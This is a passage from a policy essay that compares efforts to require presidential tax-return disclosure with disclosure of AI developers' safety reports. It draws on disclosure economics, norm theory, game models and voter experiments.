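Trump appealed Williams's ruling at the end of July (Larson, 2026, *Trump Appeals Ruling Against His IRS Audit Immunity Deal*). In September an appeals court refused to block her sanctions while the appeal is pending (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions tied to Trump's $1.8B IRS deal*). The government has also asked that court to reverse her order (Law360, *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*).

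Even if a law forced presidents to publish their tax returns, voters would learn less from the returns if presidents could also arrange for nobody to audit them.

### Bills in Congress and New York's law

Members of Congress began proposing a direct requirement before the 2016 election. In May 2016, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would have required major-party nominees to release three years of returns soon after their conventions. If a nominee refused, the Treasury would have supplied the returns for publication. In principle, this would have avoided the long fight over Neal's request, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

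The House later passed a longer requirement twice, in 2019 and 2021, as part of a package of election reforms called the For the People Act. It would have required presidents, vice presidents and candidates for those offices to disclose ten years of returns. No Republican voted for the package either time, and the Senate never passed it. Because the package also covered voter registration, redistricting and campaign finance, we can't tell from the votes how many Republicans would have opposed a bill on tax returns alone.

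The House passed a narrower bill by 222 votes to 201 on December 22, 2022, two days after the Ways and Means Committee reported on the failed audits. Only a handful of Republicans voted for it. The bill would have written the presidential audit into law and required the IRS to publish the president's returns along with reports on the audit. The Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended 12 days later. The bill would not have covered candidates who were not yet president, so it would not have made Trump's returns public in 2016.

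In July 2019, New York's governor signed a law that allows the state to give a public official's state tax returns to the chairs of three congressional committees if they ask. Trump lived and did business in New York, and state returns contain much of the same information as federal ones. Trump sued to stop any transfer, but a federal court in Washington dismissed his claims against the New York officials because it had no jurisdiction over them. Neal never asked for the state returns, in part because doing so might have weakened his case for the federal ones. New York had clear authority over its own records, so its law held up better than California's, but voters saw no returns as a result of it.

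### Privacy and the danger of selective disclosure

Opponents of compulsory disclosure also object that tax returns are private. Congress tightened section 6103 in 1976, after Nixon's White House had tried to use the IRS against his enemies. A return can reveal medical expenses, donations to a church and the income of a spouse who is not running for office. When Democrats voted to publish Trump's returns, Republicans on the committee warned that future chairs could do the same to private citizens they disliked.

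That warning applies most strongly to the route Neal used, in which one chair chooses whose returns to request and a committee majority decides whether to publish them. A rule for all nominees would remove those choices. People also give up some privacy by running for president, and the law already requires candidates to report their assets, debts and income. A spouse's finances are a harder problem, because conflicts of interest often run through a family and would be easy to hide if the rule left the spouse out.

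Brown's objection about ballots is harder to answer by redrafting, because SB 27 penalized voters as well as the candidate. A Republican in California who wanted to vote for Trump would have lost that chance because Trump declined to release his tax returns. Fines, or publication by the Treasury as in Wyden's bill, would put pressure on the candidate without taking a name off the ballot. A rich candidate might just pay the fine, so publication looks more promising, provided the president cannot order the Treasury to ignore the law.

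### How the two-term limit became law

Another presidential custom, serving no more than two terms, did become law after a president broke it. George Washington left office after two terms, and no president served a third for well over a century. Ulysses Grant sought the Republican nomination for a third term in 1880 but failed to get it, and Theodore Roosevelt ran again in 1912 and lost. Franklin Roosevelt then won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944.

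Roosevelt died in April 1945. Republicans won control of Congress the next year, and in March 1947 Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Enough states had ratified it by February 1951, a little over ten years after Roosevelt broke the custom.

Partisanship alone cannot explain why the term-limit amendment succeeded and the tax bills failed. Republicans had called for a term limit in their 1940 platform, and every Republican who voted on the amendment in the House supported it. But 47 House Democrats also voted for it, and it needed approval from two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. The tax bills had a lower formal threshold for passage but never drew similar support from the other party.

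Timing probably helped the amendment pass. It was partly a rebuke to Roosevelt, but he had died, and its text exempted Harry Truman, the president at the time, so Democrats could vote for it without hurting their own leader. California, by contrast, passed SB 27 as an urgent measure so that it would apply in 2020, when Trump was seeking reelection. The text named nobody and covered both parties, but everyone knew it would affect Trump. When the House voted in December 2022, Trump had already announced his next campaign.

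If lawmakers act while the person who broke the norm is still powerful, that person's party will treat the rule as an attack. Waiting may produce a more durable law, but only after that person has left. The same problem could arise in AI, where a disclosure law written just after one developer withholds a report may look like a punishment for that company.

California's law also carried less authority than a constitutional amendment, which no court could strike down for conflicting with the Constitution. California was using a state's powers to regulate a national office. Congress is in a stronger position than a state, since it has required financial reports from presidential candidates since 1978, but it has lacked the votes to require their tax returns.

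A term limit is also far easier to enforce than a duty to disclose. Anyone can count how many times a person has won the presidency, and election officials can apply the rule without the candidate's cooperation. Tax returns are held by the candidate and by an agency that the president controls, and Neal's request showed how long both can resist handing them over. All these differences favored the term limit, so one success and a few failures cannot show which mattered most. The attempts to require tax returns could also still succeed, since the two-term limit took about as long to become law as has now passed since 2016.

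## What theory predicts about voluntary disclosure and norm breaking

The lack of a law would matter less if voters distrusted every candidate who withheld tax returns. In the early 1980s, economists showed that under certain conditions everyone discloses, even people with bad news, because the audience takes silence as a bad sign. They call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* lists presidents' tax forms among the situations that such models loosely fit. But Trump kept his returns private in 2016, so at least one of the conditions must have failed.

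### How silence unravels

Suppose each AI developer has a model with a safety score, q, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The developer knows its score and can publish it or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Customers reward a developer according to the score they expect its model to have. At first they assume a silent developer's model is average, so they reward that developer as if the score were 50.

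If customers treat every silent developer as a 50, a developer with a score of 80 does better by publishing, and so does every other developer above 50. Those still silent then have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. Once customers realise this, they treat silent developers as 25s, so developers between 25 and 50 do better by publishing too. That lowers the average of the silent group to 12.5, and the next round lowers it to 6.25. After seven rounds, only developers with scores below 1 are still silent. In the end everyone discloses, except perhaps a developer with a score of exactly 0, which customers would treat the same whether or not it published.

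The rounds only illustrate the reasoning. Customers who think it through will assume the worst about silence immediately, and developers who foresee this will publish at once. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, buyers can conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls assuming the worst in this way "extreme skepticism" and shows that the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

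The result does not depend on competition. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, which gives him the strongest motive to mislead. Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, there is no reason for a law to require it. But he warned that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

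### What the argument takes for granted

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that whatever sellers disclose is true. Tax returns come closer to meeting this condition than system cards do. Grossman distinguishes laws that force sellers to disclose from laws against fraud, and he argues only that disclosure laws are unnecessary. Someone who accepted his argument could still support Anthropic's proposal to make it illegal for developers to lie about following their own frameworks.

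The audience also has to know what is missing. Grossman accepts that a disclosure law may help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", and gives the example of a house with many possible defects. An AI model is more like the house than the box of apples, since few customers could list the dangerous capabilities that a developer ought to test for. But Grossman expects that under a broad duty to disclose everything important, sellers who fear lawsuits would publish so much that buyers would struggle to find what matters.

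Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has 20 test results and its readers can absorb five, it publishes the best five, and a careful reader can conclude only that the other 15 are no better than the worst of those five. That reader learns much less than from a full report, and a careless one might take the five as typical. A rule that named the tests to report would take this choice away from the developer.

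When a seller's claims are too expensive to check, Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. Only a maker of reliable cars can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms. This could work for harms that outsiders can observe and trace to the model, but not for a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer could pay.

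### What happens when disclosure is costly

In 1983, Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, c. It includes harms such as a candidate's loss of privacy, a delay to a developer's launch, or the release of details that help competitors. It excludes the harm from bad news itself, which the score already reflects.

Developers now publish only if their score is above a threshold t. The silent ones have scores between 0 and t, so silence earns their average, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same from publishing as from silence, so t − c = t/2, or t = 2c. If c is 10, developers with scores below 20 stay silent. Smith's general version of this equation implies that nobody discloses once c reaches 50, because even a perfect score then exceeds the average by no more than the cost.

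Withholding information becomes harder as the information improves. Verrecchia later showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that the disclosure threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, according to Richarson (2001). If developers used standard safety tests that outsiders trusted, customers would probably draw stronger conclusions from a missing result.

Smith also points out that companies gain nothing on average from voluntary disclosure, because it moves rewards from weak developers to strong ones and everyone who publishes bears the cost. With c = 10, a developer that does not yet know its score can expect 42 points, compared with 50 if no one published. Developers as a group might therefore prefer to agree in advance to stay silent, although their customers would then learn nothing.

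Good news can also be risky to publish. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party may act against a company after hearing good news about it, and the company sometimes discloses only moderate results. AI developers could face a similar problem with tests of dangerous capabilities. A result showing that a model is very good at hacking might impress some customers but alarm regulators, so ranking results on a single scale from bad to good is a simplification.

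### What happens when the audience does not react

Real audiences may pay little attention to disclosures. Suppose a share p of customers will make the same choice whatever a developer publishes, perhaps because they care only about price. Of the rest, a share n assumes that a silent developer is average, and the others are as sceptical as Grossman's buyers.

Publishing then earns a developer (1 − p)q − c from the customers who respond. Silence earns (1 − p) times a mixture of 50, from the trusting customers, and t/2, from the sceptical ones. The two are equal at the threshold, which gives:

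t = (100n + 2c/(1 − p)) / (1 + n)

The threshold cannot go above 100. The table shows some results for a cost of 10.

| Share that trusts silence (n) | Share that never reacts (p) | Threshold (t) | Developers that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 47 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 40% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 100 | None |

In the last row, every customer who pays attention is fully sceptical, but only a fifth of customers pay attention. If all developers are silent, one with a perfect score could raise its standing with those customers from 50 to 100 by publishing. Its average standing across all customers would rise by 10 points, which is exactly the cost of publishing, so it would gain nothing overall.

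Customers who never react matter only because disclosure is costly. If c and n were both zero, the threshold would be zero for any p below 1, because developers would lose nothing by satisfying the few customers who cared. Lower costs can make up for a lack of attention. With p at 0.8, cutting the cost from 10 to 2 lowers the threshold from 100 to 20. By lowering the cost, a standard template for system cards could do as much good as a campaign to get customers to read them.

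Trusting customers cause a different problem because they reward silence. With n = 0.5, a third of developers stay silent even when disclosure is free. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a related result for share prices, showing that the threshold below which a company withholds information falls as investors become more likely to be informed. Laboratory tests of unravelling can measure whether real audiences trust silence.

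In presidential elections, p is probably high, because many voters would support their party's nominee whatever a tax return showed. That could explain Trump's refusal, but earlier nominees also had loyal voters and published their returns anyway. They may have done so because a small group of undecided voters can decide a close race, which would make the benefit of disclosure large compared with the risk. They may also have feared punishment for breaking the custom itself, in addition to whatever people might infer about their taxes.

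### When nobody knows whether a test result exists

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has a particular test result, whereas everyone knew that Trump had tax returns because the law required him to file them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm future earnings. His answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

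Suppose that a share u of developers never ran a safety test and cannot prove that they didn't, while the rest know their scores. Publishing costs nothing. A silent developer is then judged by the average score of all silent developers, who either did not test (and average 50) or are hiding low scores. For scores between 0 and 100, Smith's equation gives a threshold of t = 100√u/(1 + √u), below which developers that tested stay silent. If half of developers did not test, the threshold is about 41.

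Out of 100 developers, 50 would then have no result, about 21 would hide one and only 29 would publish. Customers would treat all 71 silent developers as if they had scored 41. That would unfairly penalize the 50 with no result, who would average 50 if tested, and benefit the 21 hiding scores that average about 21. Even if only a tenth of developers had not tested, those with scores below 24 could still hide them.

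Smith thinks this explanation suits cases like drug trials, where investors do not know when a result will arrive. When managers clearly have the information, he thinks disclosure costs are a more likely reason for their silence. Safety tests resemble drug trials in this respect. If a system card does not mention a test for help with biological weapons, a reader cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or disliked the result.

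A developer can choose whether to test, whereas managers in Dye's model cannot choose whether they receive information. A law that only required developers to publish the results they had might therefore discourage testing by those that expected bad results. Requiring developers to list the tests they ran would help, since customers could then ask why one was missing. For the most serious dangers, the law might have to require testing as well as disclosure.

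These models also do not easily explain why companies often publish bad news voluntarily. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear that investors will sue if they stay silent. Both motives involve concern about how people will treat the company in future, and norms work through the same concern.

### Flouting and decomposition

As Chafetz and Pozen define it, a norm lasts partly because people expect others to disapprove if they break it. A norm of disclosure therefore adds a penalty for silence that does not depend on what people infer about the hidden document. Someone might believe that Trump's tax returns were ordinary and still object to his keeping them secret.

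Chafetz and Pozen use the term "norm destruction" for cases where a norm disappears because people openly flout it. Decomposition is slower and happens when people reinterpret the norm while claiming to comply with it. Most real cases fall between the two. Lawmakers can also replace a norm with a law, as they did with the two-term limit.

Chafetz and Pozen identify three aspects of a norm that people can reinterpret. The table gives a possible example of each for tax returns and for AI.

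| What people reinterpret | A candidate might say | A developer might say |
|---|---|---|
| What the norm requires | The main tax form is enough | A short summary counts as a system card |
| Who has to follow it | The custom is for career politicians | This model is too weak to need a report |
| When an exception applies | An audit has to finish first | A rival has already launched |

Trump's refusal had elements of both flouting and decomposition, since he spent months claiming a temporary exception before ruling out a release that year.

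Chafetz and Pozen argue that decomposition is often more dangerous than flouting, provided the norm is worth keeping. Flouting attracts attention, so the person responsible has to justify it, and opponents can protest, sue or pass a law. Someone who claims to be complying gives opponents much less to react to. The argument depends on working elections, a strong press and power spread across several institutions. Chafetz and Pozen also concede that flouting can succeed, and that political polarisation may have made its success more likely.

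The tax custom only partly fits Chafetz and Pozen's account. In 2018, they thought that many of the norms Trump attacked might emerge stronger, and they counted state bills on candidates' tax returns among the signs of resistance. That resistance did not produce a remedy. However, the incomplete returns that other candidates released in 2016 attracted little criticism, as Chafetz and Pozen would expect.

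Their argument may apply better to AI. Anyone can see that a model has launched without a system card, but it takes some expertise to notice that a card leaves out an important test. An unannounced change to a safety framework is even harder to notice, because a reader has to compare two versions of a long document. A developer that wanted to avoid its commitments would usually do better to reinterpret them than to reject them.

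### How one breach can spread

If people follow a norm partly because others do, a single breach can lead to more. In a threshold model, each actor complies only if enough others comply, and actors differ in how many they need.

Suppose ten developers all publish system cards. The first would publish whatever the others did. The second publishes only if at least one other does, the third only if at least two others do, and so on up to the tenth, which publishes only if all nine others do. As long as all ten publish, every developer's condition is met, so they all continue.

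If the most demanding developer stops publishing, each of the remaining nine still sees eight others publishing, which is enough for all of them, so the norm survives. But if the developer that would always have published stops instead, perhaps after a change of owner, the most demanding developer sees only eight others publishing, so it stops too. The next most demanding needs eight and now sees seven, so it also stops, and the collapse continues until nobody publishes.

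The number of breaches is a poor guide to how likely a norm is to collapse. Other developers may carry on as before when one with a bad record withholds a report, but many could reconsider publishing their own if one with a strong reputation for safety did the same.

A breach also shows how severely the audience punishes a refusal. Nobody knows this while everyone complies, so even a weak norm can last for decades. If the first person to refuse suffers badly, others will have more reason to comply, but if that person gets away with it, others may realise that they had overestimated the risk. Much also depends on how others interpret the breach. Postema, in *Constitutional Norms*, distinguishes people who depart from a norm without meaning to challenge it from those who want to reform it and those who want to destroy it. An isolated departure that everyone treats as an exception may change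 expectations very little.

The threshold model fits the tax custom only in part. Vance's decision not to release his returns in 2024 is consistent with it, but Pence, Biden and Harris all released theirs after Trump had refused. The two Democrats perhaps did so partly to set themselves apart from him. If enough customers valued openness, one AI developer's refusal to disclose might likewise encourage its rivals to do so.

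### Two games between developers

Whether developers can maintain a disclosure norm without a law depends on what each gains by breaking it. The tables below use invented payoffs for two developers, A and B. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In an assurance game, each developer wants to publish if the other does:

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
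| A discloses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, face the same payoffs. If B discloses, A gets 4 by disclosing and 3 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 1 by disclosing and 2 by staying silent. Both disclosing is stable, but so is both staying silent, even though each developer would prefer that both disclose. With these numbers, A should disclose if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will. A breach that lowered A's confidence in B's disclosure from 90% to 40% would change A's decision.

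In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by staying silent whatever its rival does. Here the only change is that the payoff for being the only silent developer rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because it can launch while the other is still testing:

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A stays silent | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Silence now earns A one extra point whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both stay silent and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both published. Reassuring A about B's intentions does not help, because A would stay silent even if it were certain that B would publish.

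Developers release new models regularly, so they play this game many times, which can make cooperation possible. Suppose each developer publishes until the other breaks the norm, then stays silent for good. A developer that breaks the norm gains one point now but loses two in every later round. With these payoffs, both will keep publishing if they value each round at least a third as much as the one before it. Chafetz and Pozen mention that some constitutional norms work this way, as stable outcomes of repeated games. But the arrangement weakens if a developer thinks that winning the current race would give it a lasting lead, because later rounds then matter less. The punishment also hurts the public, who would lose the second developer's reports because the first went silent.

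### What each game would need from a law

Developers in an assurance game mostly need a reason to expect that their rivals will publish. A law could give them one by setting a common deadline and format and requiring a public list of which developers have complied. The penalty could be small, because no developer wants to be the only one that doesn't publish. A voluntary agreement might work just as well if each developer could check on the others, but the White House commitments of 2023 did little to make that possible.

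In the prisoner's dilemma, a law has to impose an expected penalty for silence greater than the one point a player gains by it, and keep that penalty in place after everyone complies. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine, so if a regulator notices only one breach in four, the fine must exceed four points. The law should also cover all the serious competitors. If it applied only to A, then A would publish and get 1 while B stayed silent and got 5, so A would have good reason to lobby for repeal or move elsewhere.

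Both tables assume that developers benefit when everyone discloses, for instance because customers come to trust AI more. In the model with a fixed cost of disclosure, developers did better when everyone stayed silent. If that is closer to the truth, the benefits of disclosure go mainly to the public, and developers have no reason to agree among themselves to disclose, so only outside pressure, such as a mandate, would make them do it.

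The earlier example with 0-to-100 scores also gives a rough idea of how large a penalty has to be. To make even the worst developer publish, the expected fine must cover the cost of disclosure plus what that developer gains from customers who trust silent developers, which comes to c + 50n(1 − p). With c = 10 and n = p = 0.5, that is 22.5 points. If 80% of customers never react and the rest are sceptical, it is only 10. Voluntary disclosure fails completely in that case, but a modest fine would fix it because developers gain little by hiding when few customers are paying attention.

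Theory cannot show which of these situations AI developers are in. It does not supply values for c, n or p, and a developer could be silent because its disclosure costs are high, because its audience already trusts it, or because nobody ran the tests. Theory also cannot show that publishing a result makes a model safer.

Developers' public statements don't show which game they are in either. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely support a mandate, since it prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 2, and so could a developer in an assurance game. Their behaviour is more informative. If a rival credibly committed to publish, a developer in an assurance game would publish too, whereas one in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would take advantage by not publishing.

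## Experiments and polls on whether audiences punish silence

Theory does not predict how strongly real people react when someone withholds information. Economists have studied this with laboratory games, and political scientists have studied it by asking voters to choose between invented candidates. Polls from 2016 show what voters said about Trump's tax returns, but people often say they will punish a candidate and then don't.

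### Laboratory disclosure games

In a typical disclosure game, one player (the sender) learns a secret number and either shows it to a second player (the receiver) or says nothing. The sender cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If unravelling were complete, only senders with the lowest possible number would stay silent.

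Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game between senders and receivers and found that unravelling was incomplete. Senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones. The researchers also asked players what they expected each other to do. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average, and how much they hid depended strongly on those expectations. Unravelling was incomplete mainly because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

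Senders can have reason to hide bad numbers even when the receiver is fairly suspicious of silence. Suppose the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the average is 3. If the receiver responds to silence by guessing 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 still do better by hiding their number. A sender with a 2 will show it only if the receiver's guess is below 2.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what was withheld. Voters rarely get such feedback. They learned much of what Trump had withheld in 2016 only four years later, from the *New York Times*. An AI developer's customers might never learn the result of a test that it left out of a system card.

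Suspicion is also easier in the laboratory than in real life, because receivers know that the sender has a number, whereas a reader of a system card may not know whether the developer ran a particular test. But a laboratory game has no journalists or rivals to point out that something is missing, like those who kept pressing Romney in 2012.

### Voters and campaign transparency

The voter experiments closest to the tax-return custom concern campaign finance. *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (Wood, 2022) studied reactions to "dark money", which is political spending by groups that do not name their donors. Candidates can legally benefit from dark money, just as they can legally keep their tax returns private.

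In the first experiment, 504 people read about two candidates in a state senate primary. Julia Johnson shared the respondent's ideology, and Pearl Conley was usually 20 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. A randomly chosen group also saw each candidate's grade from transparency advocates. Johnson got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her, and Conley got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required.

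The grades lowered Johnson's favourability from 55.3 to 45.9 and raised Conley's by 4.6 points. Respondents' stated likelihood of voting for each candidate moved by similar amounts. So people punished low transparency about twice as much as they rewarded high transparency. But the experiment could not show whether voters would give up policies they liked for a more transparent candidate, because people who saw no grades liked the two candidates equally despite their different ideologies. The experiment also showed respondents the grades, whereas anyone choosing an AI model would have to look for a transparency score.

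In the second experiment, conducted in 2019, each of 1,490 people saw six pairs of primary candidates and chose one from each pair. The candidates' policies, backgrounds and finances varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each trait changes a candidate's chance of being chosen.

| What the candidate did | Compared with | Change in chance of being chosen |
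|---|---|---|
| Missed filing deadlines | Complying with disclosure law | −12 points |
| Left contributions out of required reports | Complying with disclosure law | −12 points |
| Discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors | Having that support | +6 points |
| Published more about donors than the law required | Complying with disclosure law | +2 points |
| Raised money for such a group before declaring | Having that support | +1 point (could be chance) |

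Breaking a disclosure law hurt a candidate about six times as much as voluntarily disclosing extra information helped. Wood lists releasing tax returns as an example of disclosing more than the law requires, but the experiment tested only extra donor information on a website, which probably interests voters less than a tax return.

If the result holds more widely, a mandate might add a fine and also strengthen the public's reaction to silence, because people would know the missing document was compulsory. But respondents may instead have taken a missed deadline as a sign of incompetence, and Wood notes that the word "compliance" may have drawn their attention to the law.

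The effects held when candidates shared the voter's policy views. Respondents had rated their support for an immigration policy and a sex education policy on a four-step scale. For candidates who matched the respondent's view or were one or two steps away, breaking disclosure law lowered support by 10 to 14 points, and discouraging anonymous donors raised it by 4 to 7. Candidates three steps away were too rare to say much about. The penalty for breaking the law was 14 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans, a gap that could be due to chance.

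### How partisans treat their own side

Both of Wood's experiments were set in primaries, so voters could punish a candidate without supporting the other party. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether voters would cross party lines to do so. In 2018, 1,691 American voters made 21,604 choices between invented candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party, or supporting the closure of polling stations in areas that favoured the other party.

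Across all the contests, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%. Voters were more lenient towards violations by their own party, by about 50% on one of Graham and Svolik's estimates. When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their own candidate had taken one, 54.8% still did, so only about 13% of the party's usual supporters switched.

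Random combinations of traits also produce candidates who would be unusual in real life, such as a Republican well to the left of the Democrat. Graham and Svolik therefore looked separately at contests where the Republican was to the right of the Democrat on both economic and social policy. In those contests, the penalty fell to 3.5 points, and the margin of error included zero.

If 3.5% of voters switch sides, the gap between the candidates changes by about 7 points. That could have changed the winner in only 5.1% of districts in the 2016 House elections. The national popular vote margin was under 7 points in each of the last four presidential elections, so a presidential nominee has more reason than most members of Congress to worry about a small penalty.

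Graham and Svolik seem to disagree with Wood about whether policy matters, probably because the two studies measured different things. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, 15.9% of respondents deserted an undemocratic candidate when the two candidates' policies were equally attractive or identical, and far fewer did when the policies were as far apart as possible. Wood measured how far one candidate was from the voter on one issue, in a contest within a party. Graham and Svolik measured the difference between the two candidates, which is what a voter gives up by switching. Their experiment is therefore the better test of whether people will punish a candidate when doing so means giving up policies they prefer.

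Many voters would consider undemocratic positions more serious than missing tax returns. But suppose silence about taxes drew a similar response, with 13% of the audience reacting and all of them assuming the worst. In the earlier model with scores from 0 to 100, nobody would then disclose once the burden of disclosure passed about 6.5 points.

Graham and Svolik also included some candidates who had been convicted of underpaying federal income tax, and voters punished them more severely than candidates with undemocratic positions. A conviction is much worse than a low tax bill, but the result suggests that a candidate with seriously damaging returns could lose more votes by publishing them than by breaking the norm of releasing them.

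### What voters said about Trump's returns

In May 2016 Paul Manafort, an aide to Trump, said Trump's tax returns were not an issue that "middle America is interested in". The polling firm Morning Consult then asked 2,001 registered voters whether presidential candidates should have to disclose their returns. Yokley (2016) reported in *Poll* that 67% said yes, including 60% of Republicans, and 21% said no.

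The same poll had Trump at 40%, only two points behind Clinton. Since only 21% of respondents opposed a disclosure requirement, at least nearly half of Trump's supporters must have favoured one or had no opinion, yet still supported him. People also give nothing up by agreeing with a rule in a poll, and voters seemed to like most kinds of disclosure. About half wanted candidates to publish their medical history, and 85% of Republicans thought candidates should have to provide an original birth certificate, a larger share than wanted tax returns.

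A second Morning Consult survey, which Geier (2016) described in *Voters Really Want to See Donald Trump's Tax Returns*, asked about Trump directly that August. Of 1,931 registered voters, 45% said they viewed him less favourably for withholding his returns. Among likely voters, 37% said it made them less likely to vote for him, and independents gave similar answers.

In the same survey, 41% of registered voters said they would be less likely to vote for Trump if his returns showed that he paid a lower tax rate than the average American. Taken literally, the survey answers mean that Trump would have lost almost as much support by hiding a low tax rate as by revealing it, which is close to what unravelling requires.

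Only 19% of Republicans said a low tax rate would put them off Trump, but 45% said they would be less likely to vote for him if he had given less to charity than he claimed. According to Geier, the *Washington Post* had found evidence that Trump had given less than $10,000 of his own money to charity since 2008. The compulsory financial report leaves out charitable gifts, so voters would have learned something new from his tax returns about a subject Republicans said they cared about.

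These figures don't measure how many votes Trump lost by keeping his returns private. A committed Democrat could truthfully say that Trump's secrecy made them less likely to vote for him, even if the chance was already close to zero. A Republican could say the same and still prefer him to Clinton. To estimate the loss, a researcher would need to know how many people changed their vote or stayed home because he withheld the returns.

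### Why real penalties are smaller

Research on corruption shows how much people's survey answers can differ from their behaviour. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of many experiments on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In survey experiments, where people choose between hypothetical candidates, corruption reduced a politician's vote share by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where researchers give voters information before a real election, the effect was approximately zero.

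Incerti thinks the survey figure is probably too high, because people may give the answer that makes them look good and because rejecting a hypothetical politician does not put a party they dislike in power. Conjoint experiments help by making people weigh one trait against another, but Incerti recommends judging them by realistic combinations of traits instead of the average effect of each trait. Graham and Svolik's drop from 11.7 to 3.5 points shows how large the difference can be. Wood's estimates are averages over random combinations, so they may also be too high for a real campaign.

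The field experiments' estimates could be too low, because some voters never see the information that researchers send out and others may barely notice it among everything else in a campaign. That explanation for a small effect applies less to Trump, whose refusal to release his returns was national news for months.

Real candidates have lost votes over well-publicised misconduct. The night before a special election for Montana's House seat in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most postal voters had already returned their ballots. Graham and Svolik compared the change in support for the Republican candidate since 2016 among those voters with the change among election-day voters. They estimated that Gianforte lost 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault, though he still won the election by about six points. The loss was largest in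 politically moderate areas and smaller in strongly Republican ones.

Wood also cites earlier research with Grose, which found that members of Congress lost vote share at the next election when a random Federal Election Commission audit revealed that they had broken campaign finance rules. In both cases, though, voters were reacting to something a politician had done, not to an undisclosed document.

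A few points therefore seems a more reasonable guess at what Trump lost by refusing than any estimate from the 2016 polls, and the loss could have been close to zero.

### Who might punish a silent AI developer

AI developers depend on business customers, investors, their own staff, regulators and the wider public. The experiments above tested voters and players in laboratory games, so applying their results to these audiences involves some guesswork.

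Business customers have no party loyalty, so they are more like primary voters choosing between similar candidates, whom Graham and Svolik would expect to punish most strongly. But a company that has already built its software around one model would find switching expensive, and may behave more like a loyal partisan.

Customers soon discover whether a model makes mistakes in their own work, but they are unlikely to discover whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Experience therefore will not teach them to be suspicious when a developer says nothing about that risk. Large customers could address this by requiring a system card in their contracts. Wood's results suggest that people react more strongly when someone breaks a requirement than when someone declines to volunteer information.

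Investors have money at stake and can pay specialists to read technical documents. But they would care about a missing safety test mainly if it pointed to a lawsuit, a delay or lost sales. Harm to other people might not affect the share price much.

Unlike most audiences, some staff already know what the developer has left out, so they don't have to infer it from silence. They can object internally, resign or tell outsiders, as someone inside the IRS did with Nixon's returns. A developer that relies on a few skilled researchers may worry more about their opinion than the public's, but employees who own shares have a reason to stay quiet.

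Regulators probably come closest to the sceptical buyers in Grossman's model. They deal with the same companies repeatedly, know roughly which documents to expect and can ask for what is missing. How much a developer fears a regulator's suspicion depends on whether the regulator has the power to act on it.

The general public probably resembles the voters in the Morning Consult polls, who favoured disclosure but did not necessarily act on that view. The public's main influence may be through politicians who see that a disclosure law would be popular.

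Researchers could measure how customers react to silence by studying what they buy. For example, they could compare how quickly similar companies adopted models launched with and without a system card, after allowing for price and performance. Asking buyers whether they would avoid a silent developer would be easier, but it would probably exaggerate the penalty, as surveys about corrupt politicians do.

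## Field studies of voluntary and compulsory disclosure in other industries

Economists have studied several industries where disclosure was voluntary in some places or years and compulsory in others. Unlike surveys, their data on sales, share prices and pollution show what people and firms actually did. None of these studies is a clean experiment, because firms that volunteer usually differ from those that don't, and new laws often arrive alongside other changes.

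### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to issue a grade card after each hygiene inspection, starting in January 1998. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The county had inspected restaurants for many years, but they had not displayed their results.

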